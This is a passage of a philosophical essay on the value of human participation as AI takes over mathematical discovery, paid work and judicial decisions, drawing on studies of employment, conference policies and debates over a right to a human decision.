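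A defender of participation can answer that nobody can understand a proof on someone else's behalf. Noam Nisan once told Fortnow that people understand badly written proofs better because they have to work out the details. Thinking an argument through seems to be part of understanding it, not merely a means to it, so no machine could do that for them. This gives people a permanent role in mathematics as readers, but their role as discoverers has to rest on the value of achievement, or on the claim that people who stop discovering mathematics eventually stop understanding it. The second claim is about results, and nobody has had time to test it.

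### What slower discovery would cost

An instrumentalist thinks the theorem was what mattered, and she can point to skills that people once admired and then happily gave up. In Computational Complexity's *The Calculator Transition* (2026), Fortnow recalls his father telling him that engineers in the 1950s measured their skill by how many digits of accuracy they could get from a slide rule. Pocket calculators made that skill unnecessary in the 1970s. Fortnow used his father's slide rule in a chemistry exam for fun, got inaccurate answers and ran out of time. If people prove theorems more slowly than machines do, the instrumentalist sees no more reason to preserve human proof than to preserve the slide rule. She also objects that waiting for a human proof delays everyone who could use the theorem.

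The argument is sound where people are waiting for a result, but it is hard to find anyone who was waiting for the autumn's results. Aaronson knew of no direct practical uses for any of the October results. One speeds up the Fourier transform, which computers calculate constantly, but it would save less than a billionth of the work on a billion data points. Khanna and colleagues posted a network method that improves on an earlier one, but the earlier method was already within a factor of about 4 of the ideal speed for any network a computer could store. Even for the Riemann hypothesis, Aaronson writes that a weaker result from October already had most of the consequences for number theory.

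That could change quickly. Aaronson is confident that mathematicians who understood the new ideas would find uses for them, including practical ones. He offers this as a reason to keep human understanding central to mathematics, but concedes that it fails for anyone who is happy to let AI models understand and apply the ideas too. If the models can do both, insisting that humans understand the ideas first would delay the benefits. The hospital board faces the same problem, but here nobody can yet estimate the loss.

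For now, a mathematician who chooses to work without machines loses little, and the loss is mostly her own. A modest w is enough to justify her choice, but not to justify keeping machines away from a problem, because then everyone who wants the answer would bear the loss for the sake of her achievement.

In *Owning Mathematics When Proofs Are Cheap* (2026), the Princeton computer scientist Mark Braverman argues that theorems were never what mattered. Most true theorems have no practical use, he says, so they are important only because people decide they are. People may revise that judgement when proofs become easy to produce, just as appraisers would revise the price of gold if someone invented alchemy. He thinks "value lives in human engagement rather than raw output", whether people pursue mathematics for insight, sport or joy. He also wants many mathematically trained people in government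 and industry, for the purely practical reason that society should not defer blindly to machines.

Braverman's comparison with gold makes his first argument look weaker than he intends. If mathematicians can declare that human engagement is what counts, other people can declare that it is not, and neither group would be wrong. Someone who thinks achievement is good in itself has to hold that it would be good even if the community disagreed. His stronger point is that a machine cannot decide what matters to people. But choosing which questions are worth asking is closer to human control than to participation, and a committee could do it without proving anything.

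### A conference that asks its authors to understand

The organisers of the Symposium on Theory of Computing (STOC), one of the two leading conferences in theoretical computer science, have had to turn these ideas into rules because AI now lets people write papers on important problems without understanding them. STOC's *Explaining the New Policies* lists three worries about the 2027 meeting: too many submissions to discuss properly, too many mediocre ones, and talks by authors who cannot answer basic questions about their papers.

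Authors and reviewers may use AI but must disclose it. Every listed author must be human and can appear on at most five submissions. The organisers post all submissions publicly, partly so that authors send complete papers instead of rushed drafts, and partly so that reviewers can use AI without breaching confidentiality. Authors must also record a 20- to 30-minute video explaining the work. STOC's *Author Video Instructions* allow AI to help with the slides, but a human author must give the talk and appear on screen. Reviewers don't have to watch the video, but they may reject a paper solely because the talk is poor.

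These rules protect Thurston's value and largely ignore Bradford's. Someone whose AI had every idea in a paper can submit it if she understands it well enough to explain it, but someone who proved six theorems unaided has to leave one out. The limit of five therefore reduces the demand on the committee's attention but does nothing for achievement. It may not have reduced that demand enough. The two previous meetings drew about 800 submissions each, and the committee expected 1,200 to 1,600 under ordinary growth. STOC's public list shows 1,665, though there might have been more without the limit.

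The committee's stated reasons are all instrumental. It wants to select good papers and hold a meeting where researchers learn from one another, and authors who understand their work make the meeting more useful. In Computational Complexity's *The New STOC Rules for the AI Era* (2026), Fortnow similarly reads the rules as an attempt to limit a deluge. He expects the video both to check authors' understanding and to make things somewhat harder for people who generate papers from a few prompts, but he worries that it will count against authors who are not native English speakers.

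Departments have a related problem, because they used theorems as evidence of a candidate's ability. This is also an instrumental use of proofs, and AI has made it less reliable. *How Will We Judge?* (Fortnow, 2026) quotes a statement in which theory faculty ask hiring committees to consider at most three of a candidate's works from July 2026 onwards, along with any number of earlier ones, and to test how thoroughly the candidate understands them. The cut-off date suggests that the signatories still trust an old theorem as evidence about the person who proved it.

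Disclosure is the hardest of STOC's rules to explain by its results. As Gasarch understands it, AI use will not count against a paper, and in *What is the points of AI-disclosure?* (2026) he asks what anyone is supposed to do with the information. Authors are already responsible for errors, and referees should be looking for them anyway. He wonders whether the community wants to know that a human did the work "just out of curiosity". Disclosure could still help reviewers decide which videos to watch. But if people wanted it even when it changed no decision, they would resemble the listeners who want labels on AI songs they cannot tell from human ones.

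The same question applies to having human speakers. Suppose an AI could explain each paper more clearly than its authors and answer every question from the audience. The committee's published reasons would then favour letting the AI give the talks, unless part of the meeting's purpose is for researchers to explain their work to one another.

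## Paid work when income no longer depends on it

Some mathematicians would go on proving theorems without a salary, but most people work mainly because they need the money. Suppose machines did every job at least as well as people do now, and everyone kept their present income. If people were still worse off from losing their jobs, the loss would have to be something other than wages or the goods and services their work produced.

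### What jobs provide besides money

In *The goods of work (other than money!)*, Gheaus and Herzog name four things besides money that people get from jobs. Excellence is becoming good at something and using that skill to accomplish things. Social contribution is doing something useful for other people. Community is doing things with others on fairly free and equal terms, and recognition is other people's esteem. Money cannot buy any of the four. A job can provide some of them without the rest. For example, a lonely gravedigger makes a contribution without skill, company or thanks. Some financiers before the 2008 crash had skill, company and recognition, but their work did harm.

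Gheaus and Herzog want labour markets to share these goods out fairly, mainly because most adults spend so much of the week at work that they have little chance of finding excellence or community elsewhere if their job doesn't offer it. They accept that a basic income would greatly weaken this argument, since people could afford to leave the labour market. If nobody needed a job, everyone would have time to look for these goods outside work.

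Excellence would be the easiest of the four to keep. A cellist needs difficulty and practice but not an employer, and her playing can be an achievement even if nobody needs another cellist. A job does make people persist when they would rather not, and without one many would give up the cello during the dull early years, although teachers and orchestras already help people keep going.

Community doesn't depend on employment either, since people also find it in choirs and football teams. Gheaus and Herzog think hierarchy often spoils community at work, because employees depend on their jobs more than firms depend on any one employee. A secure income would remove much of that dependence, so community might even improve. But people mostly don't choose their colleagues, and if clubs they chose replaced workplaces, they might spend more of their time with people like themselves.

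Recognition depends on what other people admire, which can change and is already only loosely connected with usefulness. Noema's *The Quest For Contributive Justice* quotes the philosopher Michael Sandel, who traces much populist anger to the prestige of people who manage money rather than produce valuable goods. If nobody had a job, being without one would presumably carry less stigma. But respect could also become harder to earn, because almost anyone can get some by doing an ordinary job reliably, while few people will get much for a hobby such as painting.

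Social contribution is the only one of the four goods that may require the work to be necessary, because somebody else has to benefit from it. It doesn't require a wage, and Gheaus and Herzog point out that people do much of the work of caring for others unpaid. But if machines already supply everything people need, it is hard to see what is left to contribute.

### Eight weeks of work in a refugee camp

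To find out what a job gives people apart from the wage, researchers have to pay some people the same amount for not working. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment* (Hussam, Kelley and colleagues, 2022) reports an experiment that did this in camps in Bangladesh for Rohingya refugees, who had fled mass violence in Myanmar. Bangladesh bars them from formal employment, and about one in ten of those aged 18 to 45 had worked in the past month. Three quarters of the 745 participants qualified as depressed.

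The researchers chose 149 blocks across three camps, with five participants in each, and assigned whole blocks at random to one of three groups:

| Group | People | Average weekly pay | In return for |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison | 165 | 50 taka ($0.60) | Answering a weekly survey |
| Cash | 165 | 450 taka ($5.30) | Answering a weekly survey |
| Work | 415 | 450 taka ($5.30) | About three days' work a week |

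Four times a day, the workers recorded what neighbours of their own sex were doing, using a worksheet that required no reading. The work took about two and a half hours a day for eight weeks. The researchers told them that the records would help aid organisations understand life in the camps and improve their services. Everyone who was offered the job took it.

Hussam and colleagues measured wellbeing with an index of depression, stress, life satisfaction, self-worth, sociability, stability and sense of control. The work group scored 0.21 units higher than the comparison group, about four times the effect of cash alone. Workers also did better on simple memory and arithmetic tests and were less likely to feel ill. For scale, the World Bank's *Valuing work and the nonmonetary, psychosocial value of employment* cites a counselling programme for Rohingya mothers in the same camps. The programme's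 44 weekly sessions improved mental health by 0.15 standard deviations, compared with 0.24 for eight weeks of work.

Men gained the most from working. *The Psychosocial Value of Employment in Refugee Camps*, a summary by IPA, the research organisation that ran the experiment, reports that employed men were 30% less likely to be moderately or severely depressed than men without the job. Women also benefited from the job, but they benefited nearly as much from cash alone.

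At the end, the researchers offered the workers another week at various rates of pay, including nothing. Hussam and colleagues report that 66% were willing to forgo cash payments to keep working for free. IPA reports that 69% would work the week unpaid, and that 77% of those, or about 53% of all the workers, would also turn down at least 200 taka to do so. Average savings at the start of the study were 195 taka, so even on the lower figure, more than half of these very poor people would have given up more than that to work a week unpaid.

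The cash group received the same money, so income cannot explain the difference between the two groups, but almost any other feature of the job could. The Joint Data Center's *The Psychosocial Value of Employment*, a review of the study, reports little evidence that the gains came from the social side of the work or its aim of helping the community. Workers did come to feel more valuable to their families. They also gained more when they worked more days, so the benefit did not come only from being able to say they had a job.

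A hedonist can accept all these findings. In a summary for Harvard, Duarte writes of "the intrinsic benefits of work", but he means benefits other than pay. Feeling less depressed is an effect of working, so it belongs in R along with the wage. If a football league or a drug raised the index by 0.21, the hedonist would consider it as good as the job. The equal-results test would need a comparison with people who felt equally well without working. No wellbeing index can be used to make that comparison, because any difference it measures is another result.

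The offer of an unpaid week comes closer, since the workers had to give something up to accept it. But they had just learned over eight weeks that the job made them feel better, and they may have accepted in order to keep feeling that way.

The camps are also a poor model of a rich society without jobs. The law kept the refugees idle, and many were traumatised. People with money and freedom of movement would have many more ways to fill a day. The World Bank mentions tentative evidence that cash without work lowered men's sense of their standing in the family. If that came from an expectation that men should earn, the effect might disappear in a society where nobody earned. The refugees worked only about seven and a half hours a week. If so little regular occupation does so much good, people could perhaps get most of the benefit from an unpaid duty on two mornings a week.

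### Marienthal

The best-known study of people without jobs took place in Marienthal, an Austrian village of 1,500 people whose textile factory had closed. In *An unemployed village*, Lazarsfeld (1932) reported that all but 80 of them were without work. They had more free time than ever, which Lazarsfeld called "a delusive gift", but they did less with it. Borrowing from the free library fell by half, and people stopped reading newspapers even when they were free.

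The villagers of Marienthal were also very poor, living on about one schilling a day each. Those whose attitude Lazarsfeld classed as unbroken had an average of 34 schillings a month, while those he classed as broken had 23. Marienthal therefore cannot show what happens when people lose their jobs but keep their incomes. It is some evidence, however, that the stigma of unemployment is not the main problem, because hardly anyone there had a job.

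Lazarsfeld returned to the subject about forty years later, in a foreword to the American edition of *Marienthal*, by Jahoda, Lazarsfeld and Zeisel. Austria had given its unemployed money, while the United States had given many of its unemployed public work, which critics mocked as "boondoggles". Lazarsfeld thought the boondoggle deserved a memorial celebration because it had left people with something to do. He also suggested that the early Nazi movement succeeded partly because it took unemployed men into barracks and kept them busy with paramilitary training, which held their personalities together.

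If he was right, an occupation can restore people whether it is useful, useless or evil. That would support the hedonist's reading of the refugee experiment, that the workers needed something to do more than they needed to contribute. It would also mean that a rise in workers' wellbeing is poor evidence that they contributed anything.

### The case against employment

In *Automation and Utopia*, Danaher (2019) argues that work is bad for most people most of the time, in ways they don't always appreciate. He thinks people should hate their jobs even if they enjoy them. By work he means activity done for economic reward, so his criticism doesn't apply to unpaid carpentry. He complains that employers dominate their workers, jobs have become insecure and fragmented, the rewards are unfair, work takes over the rest of life, and most workers are unhappy in their jobs.

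Most of these complaints depend on people needing the wage. An employer has much less power over someone who can quit and still pay the rent, and insecurity matters less if losing a job doesn't mean losing income. Guaranteeing everyone's income therefore weakens both Danaher's case against jobs and Gheaus and Herzog's case for sharing out the good ones. The people still working would mostly be those who liked it. Danaher gives good reasons to free people from having to work, but little reason to refuse jobs to people who want them.

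He also cares about participation, and warns in the same book that automation outside work could block human achievement and turn people into passive recipients of benefits who no longer bring about change themselves. A person can consistently want to abolish employment and be alarmed at the prospect of having nothing to do that matters.

Workers would gladly give up parts of their jobs. In *Will AI Agents Free Us From Meaningless Work?*, Ghia, Ranjit and colleagues (2026) asked 202 US workers about 171 computer-based tasks they knew well. The study drew on the anthropologist David Graeber's idea of "bullshit jobs", which even the people who do them find pointless. Workers rated their agreement with five statements, such as that the task felt pointless or that nothing important would change if they stopped doing it. They also rated, on a five-point scale, how much of the task they would want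 an AI to do if it could do all of it. A rise of one standard deviation in the pointlessness score was associated with a 0.39-point rise in the desire for automation.

People therefore don't seem to value taking part in just anything. One nurse found ordering and interpreting diagnostic tests highly purposeful but saw less meaning in recording vital signs. The study cannot separate pointlessness from tedium, since routine tasks tended to score high on the scale and people may simply have wanted to be rid of the routine. A task can also feel pointless to the person doing it and still be useful to others. Processing loan applications scored high, for example, but borrowers need it done.

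One of the five statements is awkward for anyone who hopes to preserve jobs that machines can do. A radiographer can say today that something important would change if she stopped working, because patients would wait longer for their scans. Once a machine is available to take over, she could stop without patients noticing. By that measure, machines could make nearly every task feel like the ones that workers in the study by Ghia and colleagues most wanted to give away.

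### Whether purpose depends on being needed

Many Americans expect AI to weaken people's sense of purpose. *Human Purpose in Peril*, an Elon University survey (Rainie and Anderson, 2026), asked a representative sample of 1,505 US adults in May 2026 to choose between two statements. Of these, 64% agreed that AI "will undermine our sense of purpose and meaning in life" by "replacing human beings in most tasks", while 36% preferred the statement that AI "will allow us to find greater purpose and meaning in life" by "freeing human beings from most routine tasks".

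Someone could reasonably agree with both statements, because they describe different futures and only the second limits the change to routine tasks. When Rainie and Anderson asked separately how confident people were that others would keep their motivation and sense of purpose as AI advances, 46% were not confident, 15% were confident, and the other 39% were somewhere in between. Few AI chatbot users report this loss themselves so far, with only 5% saying that thinking about AI made them feel useless always or very often, but most working people still have jobs that can make them feel useful. Both statements also concern a *sense* of purpose, which an instrumentalist can worry about losing as much as anyone.

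Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, expects people to keep a sense of purpose. In his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*, he argued that a task is not meaningless just because an AI could do it better, since most people are not the best in the world at anything and don't much mind. He thought meaning comes mostly from relationships rather than economic labour. He expected people to stay employed as long as AI was better at only 90% of the work, because they would concentrate on the remaining 10% and earn more from it. In the long run, he thought AI would become too capable and too cheap for this to last.

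Amodei's comparison with people who are not the best at anything overlooks that such people can still be needed. A mediocre plumber has customers because the best plumber is busy, and she can know that without her a kitchen would have stayed flooded. Machines that can be copied as often as anyone likes are always available. Amodei is probably right that people can bear being worse than a machine, as chess players do, but being unnecessary is different, and most adults have little experience of it.

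He has since become gloomier about employment. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), he doubts that the labour market will adjust as it did when machines replaced farm workers, and concludes that "in the end AI will be able to do everything". He suggests that companies may be able to keep paying employees long after those employees stop providing economic value in the traditional sense. His view of human purpose has not changed, though he adds that society must break the link between producing economic value and self-worth.

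In June he discussed paying for a basic income by taxing relevant companies or raising the capital gains tax, according to Wilkins (2026), in *Dario Amodei Suggested That Hyper-Addictive Video Games Could Be Used*. Wilkins also relays a Wall Street Journal report that Amodei, before he left OpenAI in 2020, had defended immersive video games as an answer to unrest among people who had lost their jobs. Whether he still believes this is unclear. A basic income would replace the wage, and games might fill the day, but neither would make anyone needed. (Nor would they restore the bargaining power that people have while the economy depends on their labour.)

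In *The Danger Of Superhuman AI Is Not What You Think*, the philosopher Shannon Vallor (2024) objects to measuring people against machines by the tasks they perform. She recalls asking the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio how a system without empathy, moral intelligence or conscious self-reflection could become superhuman merely by solving problems faster. "Aren't we more than that?" she asked. She argues that calling such systems superhuman devalues human agency and hides what people care about in being human.

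Vallor's objection does not depend on how many tasks machines can do, so their progress since 2024 does not weaken it. But it could support either side of the argument about jobs. One could infer that a nurse contributes something that no list of her tasks contains, so a machine that did every task on the list would not have replaced her. One could also infer that a nurse who loses all her tasks has lost nothing that made her valuable as a person, so she has less reason to cling to them. Vallor is persuasive that redundancy is no disgrace, but many redundant people would agree with her and still want to be of use.

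### Jobs kept for the worker's sake

A society could respond by keeping jobs it no longer needs. Suppose a town owns a driverless bus but leaves it in the garage so a driver can keep her route. The two buses are equally safe and punctual, the driver would receive the same income if she stayed home, and she knows all this. Is she still contributing?

Like the hospital board when its machine is switched off, the driver does something that would have been done without her, so she cannot honestly think her passengers are better off because she came to work. If the town runs the route for her benefit, they are even doing her a favour by getting on. She can still take pride in having driven well, and passengers can sincerely thank her for the ride.

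A job created for the worker's benefit can still be valuable to the worker. Between 2020 and 2024, the Austrian employment service guaranteed a job to every long-term unemployed resident of the municipality that includes Marienthal. In *Employing the unemployed of Marienthal*, Kasy and Lehner (2025) evaluated the scheme by starting some of the first 62 participants four months later than the rest and comparing the two groups. The organisers designed the jobs to suit the participants, who almost certainly knew that the jobs existed for their benefit. Nobody turned down a job after the preparatory training. Participants still gained social contacts, recognition and a sense of collective purpose, and later surveys found that these gains largely lasted.

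Participants' incomes rose too, so the scheme, unlike the refugee experiment, does not isolate the value of working. Kasy and Lehner also found that people felt better and more included while still waiting to start, before they had contributed anything. But most participants worked on municipal projects that presumably nobody else was about to do. A worker can still contribute through a job created entirely for the worker's sake if the work would otherwise have gone undone, but capable machines would make such work very scarce.

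In *Good Work*, Tyssedal argues that contributing is good for a worker only if she values it, and that people mostly want work if they want part of their lives to be about the good of others. This creates a problem for a bus driver once a machine drives better than she does. If the driverless bus would have fewer accidents, a driver who cares about her passengers should want it on the road, while one who doesn't care could keep her job without qualms but would get no good from contributing. A driver can care about her passengers and still be glad to keep the job only when the results are nearly equal. Passengers might accept slightly worse service for her sake, as friends will eat a dry cake because someone baked it for them, but they would not accept many injuries.

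The town could hide the driverless bus from her. She would then feel needed, and a hedonist could object only that she might find out. Most people would find this insulting, but that may be because the town is lying to her. The refugee camp lets us test the idea without deception. Suppose a flood had destroyed all the worksheets before anyone read them, and the workers never heard about it. Their wellbeing would have risen by the same 0.21. If you think this would be bad for the workers as well as the aid organisations, you value contributing apart from the feeling of contributing. I don't expect everyone to agree, and it is consistent to feel sorry only for the aid organisations.

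The bus driver would be in a better position if passengers wanted a person to drive them. Susskind, in *What will remain for people to do*, expects some tasks to stay with people even if machines can do everything more productively, partly because customers may prefer a process without automation and partly because some decisions seem to require human moral judgement. Such work is not make-work, because a machine cannot provide what the customer wants. But this applies to the bus driver only if passengers prefer her driving, since those who choose her bus out of pity keep her employed without needing her to drive.

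People seem most secure in their usefulness when they themselves are part of what someone else wants, as when they visit a lonely neighbour or teach a grandchild to fish. Few of these activities are jobs, and a wage can spoil them, because a neighbour who learns that the town has been paying his visitor may well wish she hadn't come.

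## Courts and the right to a human decision

If there is a reason to keep human judges besides the quality of their decisions, it is probably that the people they judge have a claim to be judged by a human. Nobody proposes keeping judges because they enjoy the work. Hospital patients might similarly claim that beds should be allocated by someone who can answer to them. European law already gives people a limited right to a human decision, though critics of that right think it mostly protects worse decisions.

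### What the law protects

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people "the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing" if the decision has legal effects for them or affects them about as seriously. Examples in the regulation include hiring without human involvement and the automatic refusal of online credit applications. The regulation permits such decisions when they are necessary for a contract, when EU or national law authorises them, or when the person explicitly consents. In the contract and consent cases, the person can still ask for a human to intervene and can contest the result.

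The consent exception lets people waive their claim to human involvement. Criminal cases fall under a separate directive, and its Article 11, *Automated individual decision-making*, has no such exception. A defendant could not choose to be tried by a machine unless a law authorised it and guaranteed at least the right to human intervention.

The Court of Justice of the EU's *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA ruling, closed an obvious loophole in Article 22. A lender had refused a woman known as OQ a loan after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, gave it negative information about her. SCHUFA told OQ her score but kept the details of the calculation secret, and said that its clients made the decisions. On that view, SCHUFA owed her no explanation because it had not made the decision, and the lender could not give her one because it did not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

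The court held that the score is itself an automated decision, "prohibited in principle", if lenders give it a determining role, according to its press release *The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) opposes two data processing practices* (2023). A bank employee may well have handled the application, but Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* notes that a low score led the bank to refuse in almost all cases.

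Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires the makers of high-risk AI systems, including tools that help judges interpret and apply the law, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseer must be able to understand the system's limits, disregard or reverse its output, and stop it. This protects human control over the system, whereas Article 22 of the GDPR asks for some human participation in the decision itself.

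American law has no equivalent of Article 22, but the Wisconsin Supreme Court came close to one in *State v. Loomis* (2016). Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a risk score from a program whose workings he could not examine. The court rejected his challenge, partly because the program used only public records and information he had supplied, which he could dispute. But it also ruled that such a score may not be "the determinative factor" in deciding whether an offender can safely stay in the community. *A Right to a Human Decision*, by the law professor Aziz Huq (2020), takes this to mean that a human judge has to remain involved.

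In November 2025 the European Commission proposed loosening Article 22 as part of a package of changes called the Digital Omnibus. Under the proposal, a company could treat an automated decision as necessary for a contract even if a person could have made it. AK Europa (2026), which represents Austrian employees in Brussels, described the change as a move away from a general ban. The member states' first draft in reply was the Council of the EU's *Presidency compromise text on Omnibus VII* (2026), dated 20 February. According to *Assessment of the first draft* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, this draft appears to drop the changes to Article 22. The text was still under negotiation in March.

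The EU handled the AI Act separately and faster because deadlines were due in August 2026, as the law firm Addleshaw Goddard (2026) explains. The Parliament and the Council provisionally agreed on 7 May to set new dates, and the Parliament adopted its position on 16 June, according to Digital Policy Alert's *European Parliament and Council of the EU reached provisional agreement*.

### Judges and algorithms at bail hearings

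Laws like these lead to worse decisions if machines decide better than people. The best-known evidence that they might comes from New York City bail hearings, where a judge decides whether a defendant goes home or waits for trial in jail. In *Human Decisions and Machine Predictions*, Kleinberg, Lakkaraju and colleagues (2018) trained an algorithm on cases from 2008 to 2013 to predict who would fail to appear in court, the only risk judges were supposed to consider under New York law.

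The algorithm ranked defendants by risk, and Kleinberg and colleagues calculated what would have happened if the city had jailed the riskiest. Nobody can observe whether a jailed defendant would have come back to court, so they estimated this from similar defendants whom judges had released. They also used the fact that some judges release more people than others while hearing much the same mix of cases. Their headline projections, in which "crime" mainly means failing to appear, were:

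| If the algorithm had | Projected change |
|---|---|
| Jailed as many people as the judges did | Up to 24.7% less crime |
| Allowed as much crime as the judges did | Up to 41.9% fewer people jailed |

For every 100 people the judges jailed, the algorithm would have had to jail only about 58. Huq cites a similar projection for domestic violence cases, where letting an algorithm decide would have cut the share of released defendants who reoffended from 20% to 10%.

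Newer comparisons of judges and algorithms are less one-sided. In *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion*, Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2023) studied bail judges who could override an algorithm's recommendation. When they did, 90% of the judges performed worse than the algorithm, most of them no better than chance, while the other 10% outperformed it. In *Does AI Help Humans Make Better Decisions?*, Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues (2024) ran a trial that randomly varied whether a judge saw a risk score. Seeing the score did not make the judge's decisions noticeably more accurate, and replacing the judge with the score or a language model would have made them worse. However, the score was a simple points system, and the language model was much weaker than those of late 2026.

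It is therefore realistic to suppose that a machine could err half as often as a judge in some bail decisions. This is more speculative for verdicts, because often nobody can establish afterwards whether a convicted person was guilty, whereas court records show whether a defendant on bail skipped court.

Tasioulas (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence, Humanistic Ethics*, objects to treating bail decisions as predictions. A judge may also consider how serious the charge is and what will happen to the defendant's children if she is jailed. Releasing a risky defendant for her children's sake is not necessarily an error, though Kleinberg and colleagues would count it as one in their figures if she missed her court date. The objection is weaker where the law requires judges to consider only whether the defendant will return, as New York's did.

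### Huq's case for a better decision

Huq looks for a justification for the right to a human decision and finds none. Accuracy does not provide one, because the evidence often favours machines. He also rejects the argument that the right lets people take part in their own cases. Criminal defendants mostly exercise their right to a defence by letting a lawyer speak for them, which suggests that the law does not value personal participation for its own sake.

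He also doubts that facing a human is more dignified. In a busy welfare office or criminal court, an official may judge someone in a few minutes, in public, and take a dislike to them. He notes that people who use a therapy chatbot find it easier to talk to because they "don't feel judged".

The hardest case for Huq is that of Catherine Taylor, an Arkansas woman who was denied federal housing assistance because an automated background check wrongly flagged her. The mistake was discovered only because one conscientious official looked into it. Her case seems to be a clear reason to let everyone in her position ask for such an official. Huq answers that people with bad cases will ask too, and that reviewers will wrongly approve some of them.

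Suppose a machine refuses 1,000 applicants and 50 of the refusals are mistakes. All 1,000 appeal to a human reviewer, who corrects 80% of the mistakes but also reverses 10% of the correct refusals. The reviewer helps 40 people like Taylor and wrongly approves 95 others, so the number of mistakes rises from 50 to 105. These figures are invented, and a wrongful refusal may well be worse than a wrongful approval. Huq gives the real example of federal sentencing, where differences between judges grew sharply after the US Supreme Court freed them from binding guidelines in 2005. By one estimate, a defendant could get a sentence six months longer just by being assigned a harsh judge.

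Instead of a right to a human decision, Huq would give people a right to "a well-calibrated machine decision." Agencies would have to use sound data, test their systems and respect privacy, equality and due process, and people could complain that a system was faulty. The Regulatory Review's *A Right to a Better Decision* endorses the idea and suggests people may come to demand decisions by AI. Solove and Matsumi (2023) object in *AI, Algorithms, and Awful Humans* that arguments for machine decisions based on human failings overlook the emotional and moral side of making decisions about people.

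Huq partly agrees with them. He would not let machines make morally charged decisions, including those in many civil and criminal trials, and he applies his argument mainly to high-volume predictions, such as those for bail and benefits eligibility. In 2020 he thought machines would be unable to handle moral questions for the foreseeable future. He bases this limit on what machines can do, not on what people are owed, so it would disappear if machines came to handle moral questions as well as judges do.

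Most of his argument is about results, where it is persuasive. It is much weaker when a human and a machine decide equally well. He calls the remaining demand for a human "little more than an aesthetic preference", but in a footnote he considers the view that a state's moral authority depends on citizens taking part personally in its legal processes. He admits that he may not have a complete response, and says only that he does not find this view compelling.

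Some of the remaining reasons for having human judges also depend on results. Lat's *AI Can Assist Human Judges, But It Can't Replace Them (Yet)* mentions research suggesting that people see human judges as fairer than AI judges. If that makes people more willing to obey human courts, it is a good reason to keep human judges, but it would no longer hold if people came to trust machines.

### A defendant's choice

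Suppose a country lets each defendant choose between a human judge and a machine that makes half as many mistakes. The judge convicts 4 of every 100 innocent defendants and acquits 20 of every 100 guilty ones, while the machine convicts 2 and acquits 10.

An innocent defendant has an obvious reason to choose the machine, while a guilty one would prefer the judge, whose mistakes are more likely to set him free. Choosing the judge would soon look like a confession, so innocent people who wanted a human on principle would hesitate to ask for one. We would therefore learn very little about the value of human judges by counting who chose them. It is more useful to ask what an innocent person, knowing these figures, would give up by choosing the machine.

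Tasioulas argues that people care about how a decision is made as well as its outcome, and he compares a cancer diagnosis with a criminal sentence. A patient mostly wants an accurate diagnosis and doesn't mind whether a doctor or a machine makes it. In his view, a defendant sentenced by a robot loses something important, "the ideal of reciprocity among fellow citizens", even if the robot is less biased. She may also not get an explanation she can recognise as a reason for imprisoning her.

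A criminal trial includes something like a diagnosis, because the court has to find out what happened before the community condemns the offender and decides what to do with him. Condemnation plausibly means something only if it comes from people, which would make the human role part of the act and not just a means to it. That argument is harder to make about finding out who was at the scene of a burglary. An innocent defendant wants the court to get that right, and if she is wrongly condemned, it is no better for her that her fellow citizens did it rather than a machine.

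Sentencing suits Tasioulas's argument better. He holds that values such as mercy and justice often cannot be measured on one scale, so several sentences may be defensible and none of them best. If three, four and five years are all defensible for the same robbery, a judge who chooses five has not made a mistake. The claim that a machine makes mistakes half as often then applies only to sentences outside that range.

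Tasioulas adds that people should make such choices because choosing expresses and develops their character. That is a good reason to let someone choose her own career, but an uncomfortable one for letting a judge choose whether someone else spends three or five years in prison. Tasioulas recognises that public decisions must also be consistent, but leaves open how to balance consistency against the value of choosing.

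In *Artificial Intelligence and Role-Reversible Judgment*, Brennan-Marquez and Henderson (2019) make an argument intended to hold even if machines become better than people at judging. They argue that in a democracy, those who judge should be open to being judged in the same way. A juror can look at the defendant and think that she might one day be on trial herself. No machine can be in that position, so they conclude that the legal system will not be ready for machine judges until machines can also be defendants.

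Perhaps it matters that a judge could also stand trial only because this makes judges careful. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2023) makes roughly this objection in *Role-Reversible Judgments and Related Democratic Objections to AI Judges*. He argues that exchangeable roles are a means to further ends, and that human judges may have no other way to achieve those ends but AI judges might. If so, an AI judge that was already careful would not need to be at risk of prison.

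Some human judges also cannot trade places with the people they judge. The Judicial Committee of the Privy Council in London is still the final court of appeal for several Caribbean countries, although most of its judges will never live under those countries' laws. Many people there resent this, which supports Brennan-Marquez and Henderson. But in 2018 voters in Grenada and in Antigua and Barbuda rejected proposals to move their final appeals to a Caribbean court. Some of them presumably thought that distant judges were more impartial, and accepted less role-reversibility in exchange for better decisions. An innocent defendant who picks the machine makes the same trade, with more at stake.

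Henderson and Brennan-Marquez later connected role-reversibility with mercy, which they say is "impossible, even in principle, to automate" (*Role-Reversibility, AI, and Equitable Justice*, 2023). This matters most to guilty defendants. A machine could reduce a dying man's sentence by as much as a merciful judge would, but no one who could imagine being in his place would have decided to spare him, and he might reasonably care about that. Huq replies that mercy is a poor basis for a right because nobody is entitled to it. That seems correct, although a person can want the chance of mercy without having a right to receive it.

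A third argument is that a verdict has to come from someone who can answer for it. Tasioulas asks how it would feel to live under machines that do not share in human solidarity and cannot be held accountable as a judge can. Ebrahimi Afrouzi (2024) adds in *John Robots, Thurgood Martian, and the Syntax Monster* that an AI could correctly predict what a good judge would decide and still not reach a proper judicial decision, because its answer would come from correlations, such as patterns of syntax in legal texts, rather than from the reasons that justify the verdict.

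AI systems can now write out legal reasoning, so an AI judge could give reasons for its verdicts. Those reasons may not be what produced the verdict, but a human judge can also decide first and find her reasons afterwards. Human courts are also less answerable than the argument implies. American judges are generally immune from lawsuits over their rulings, and jurors usually give no reasons for their verdicts.

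Still, a judge who convicts a man has to believe, or at least be prepared to say, that he is guilty. He can ask her to reconsider, and if she learns years later that he was innocent, she can be sorry for convicting him. If a machine convicted him, the officials who installed it could answer for using it and point out that it convicts half as many innocent people, but none of them would have judged him guilty. I think this would be a good reason to prefer the judge if she and the machine made equally few mistakes, and the most convincing of the three reasons, because it does not depend on her being more careful or more likely to be right.

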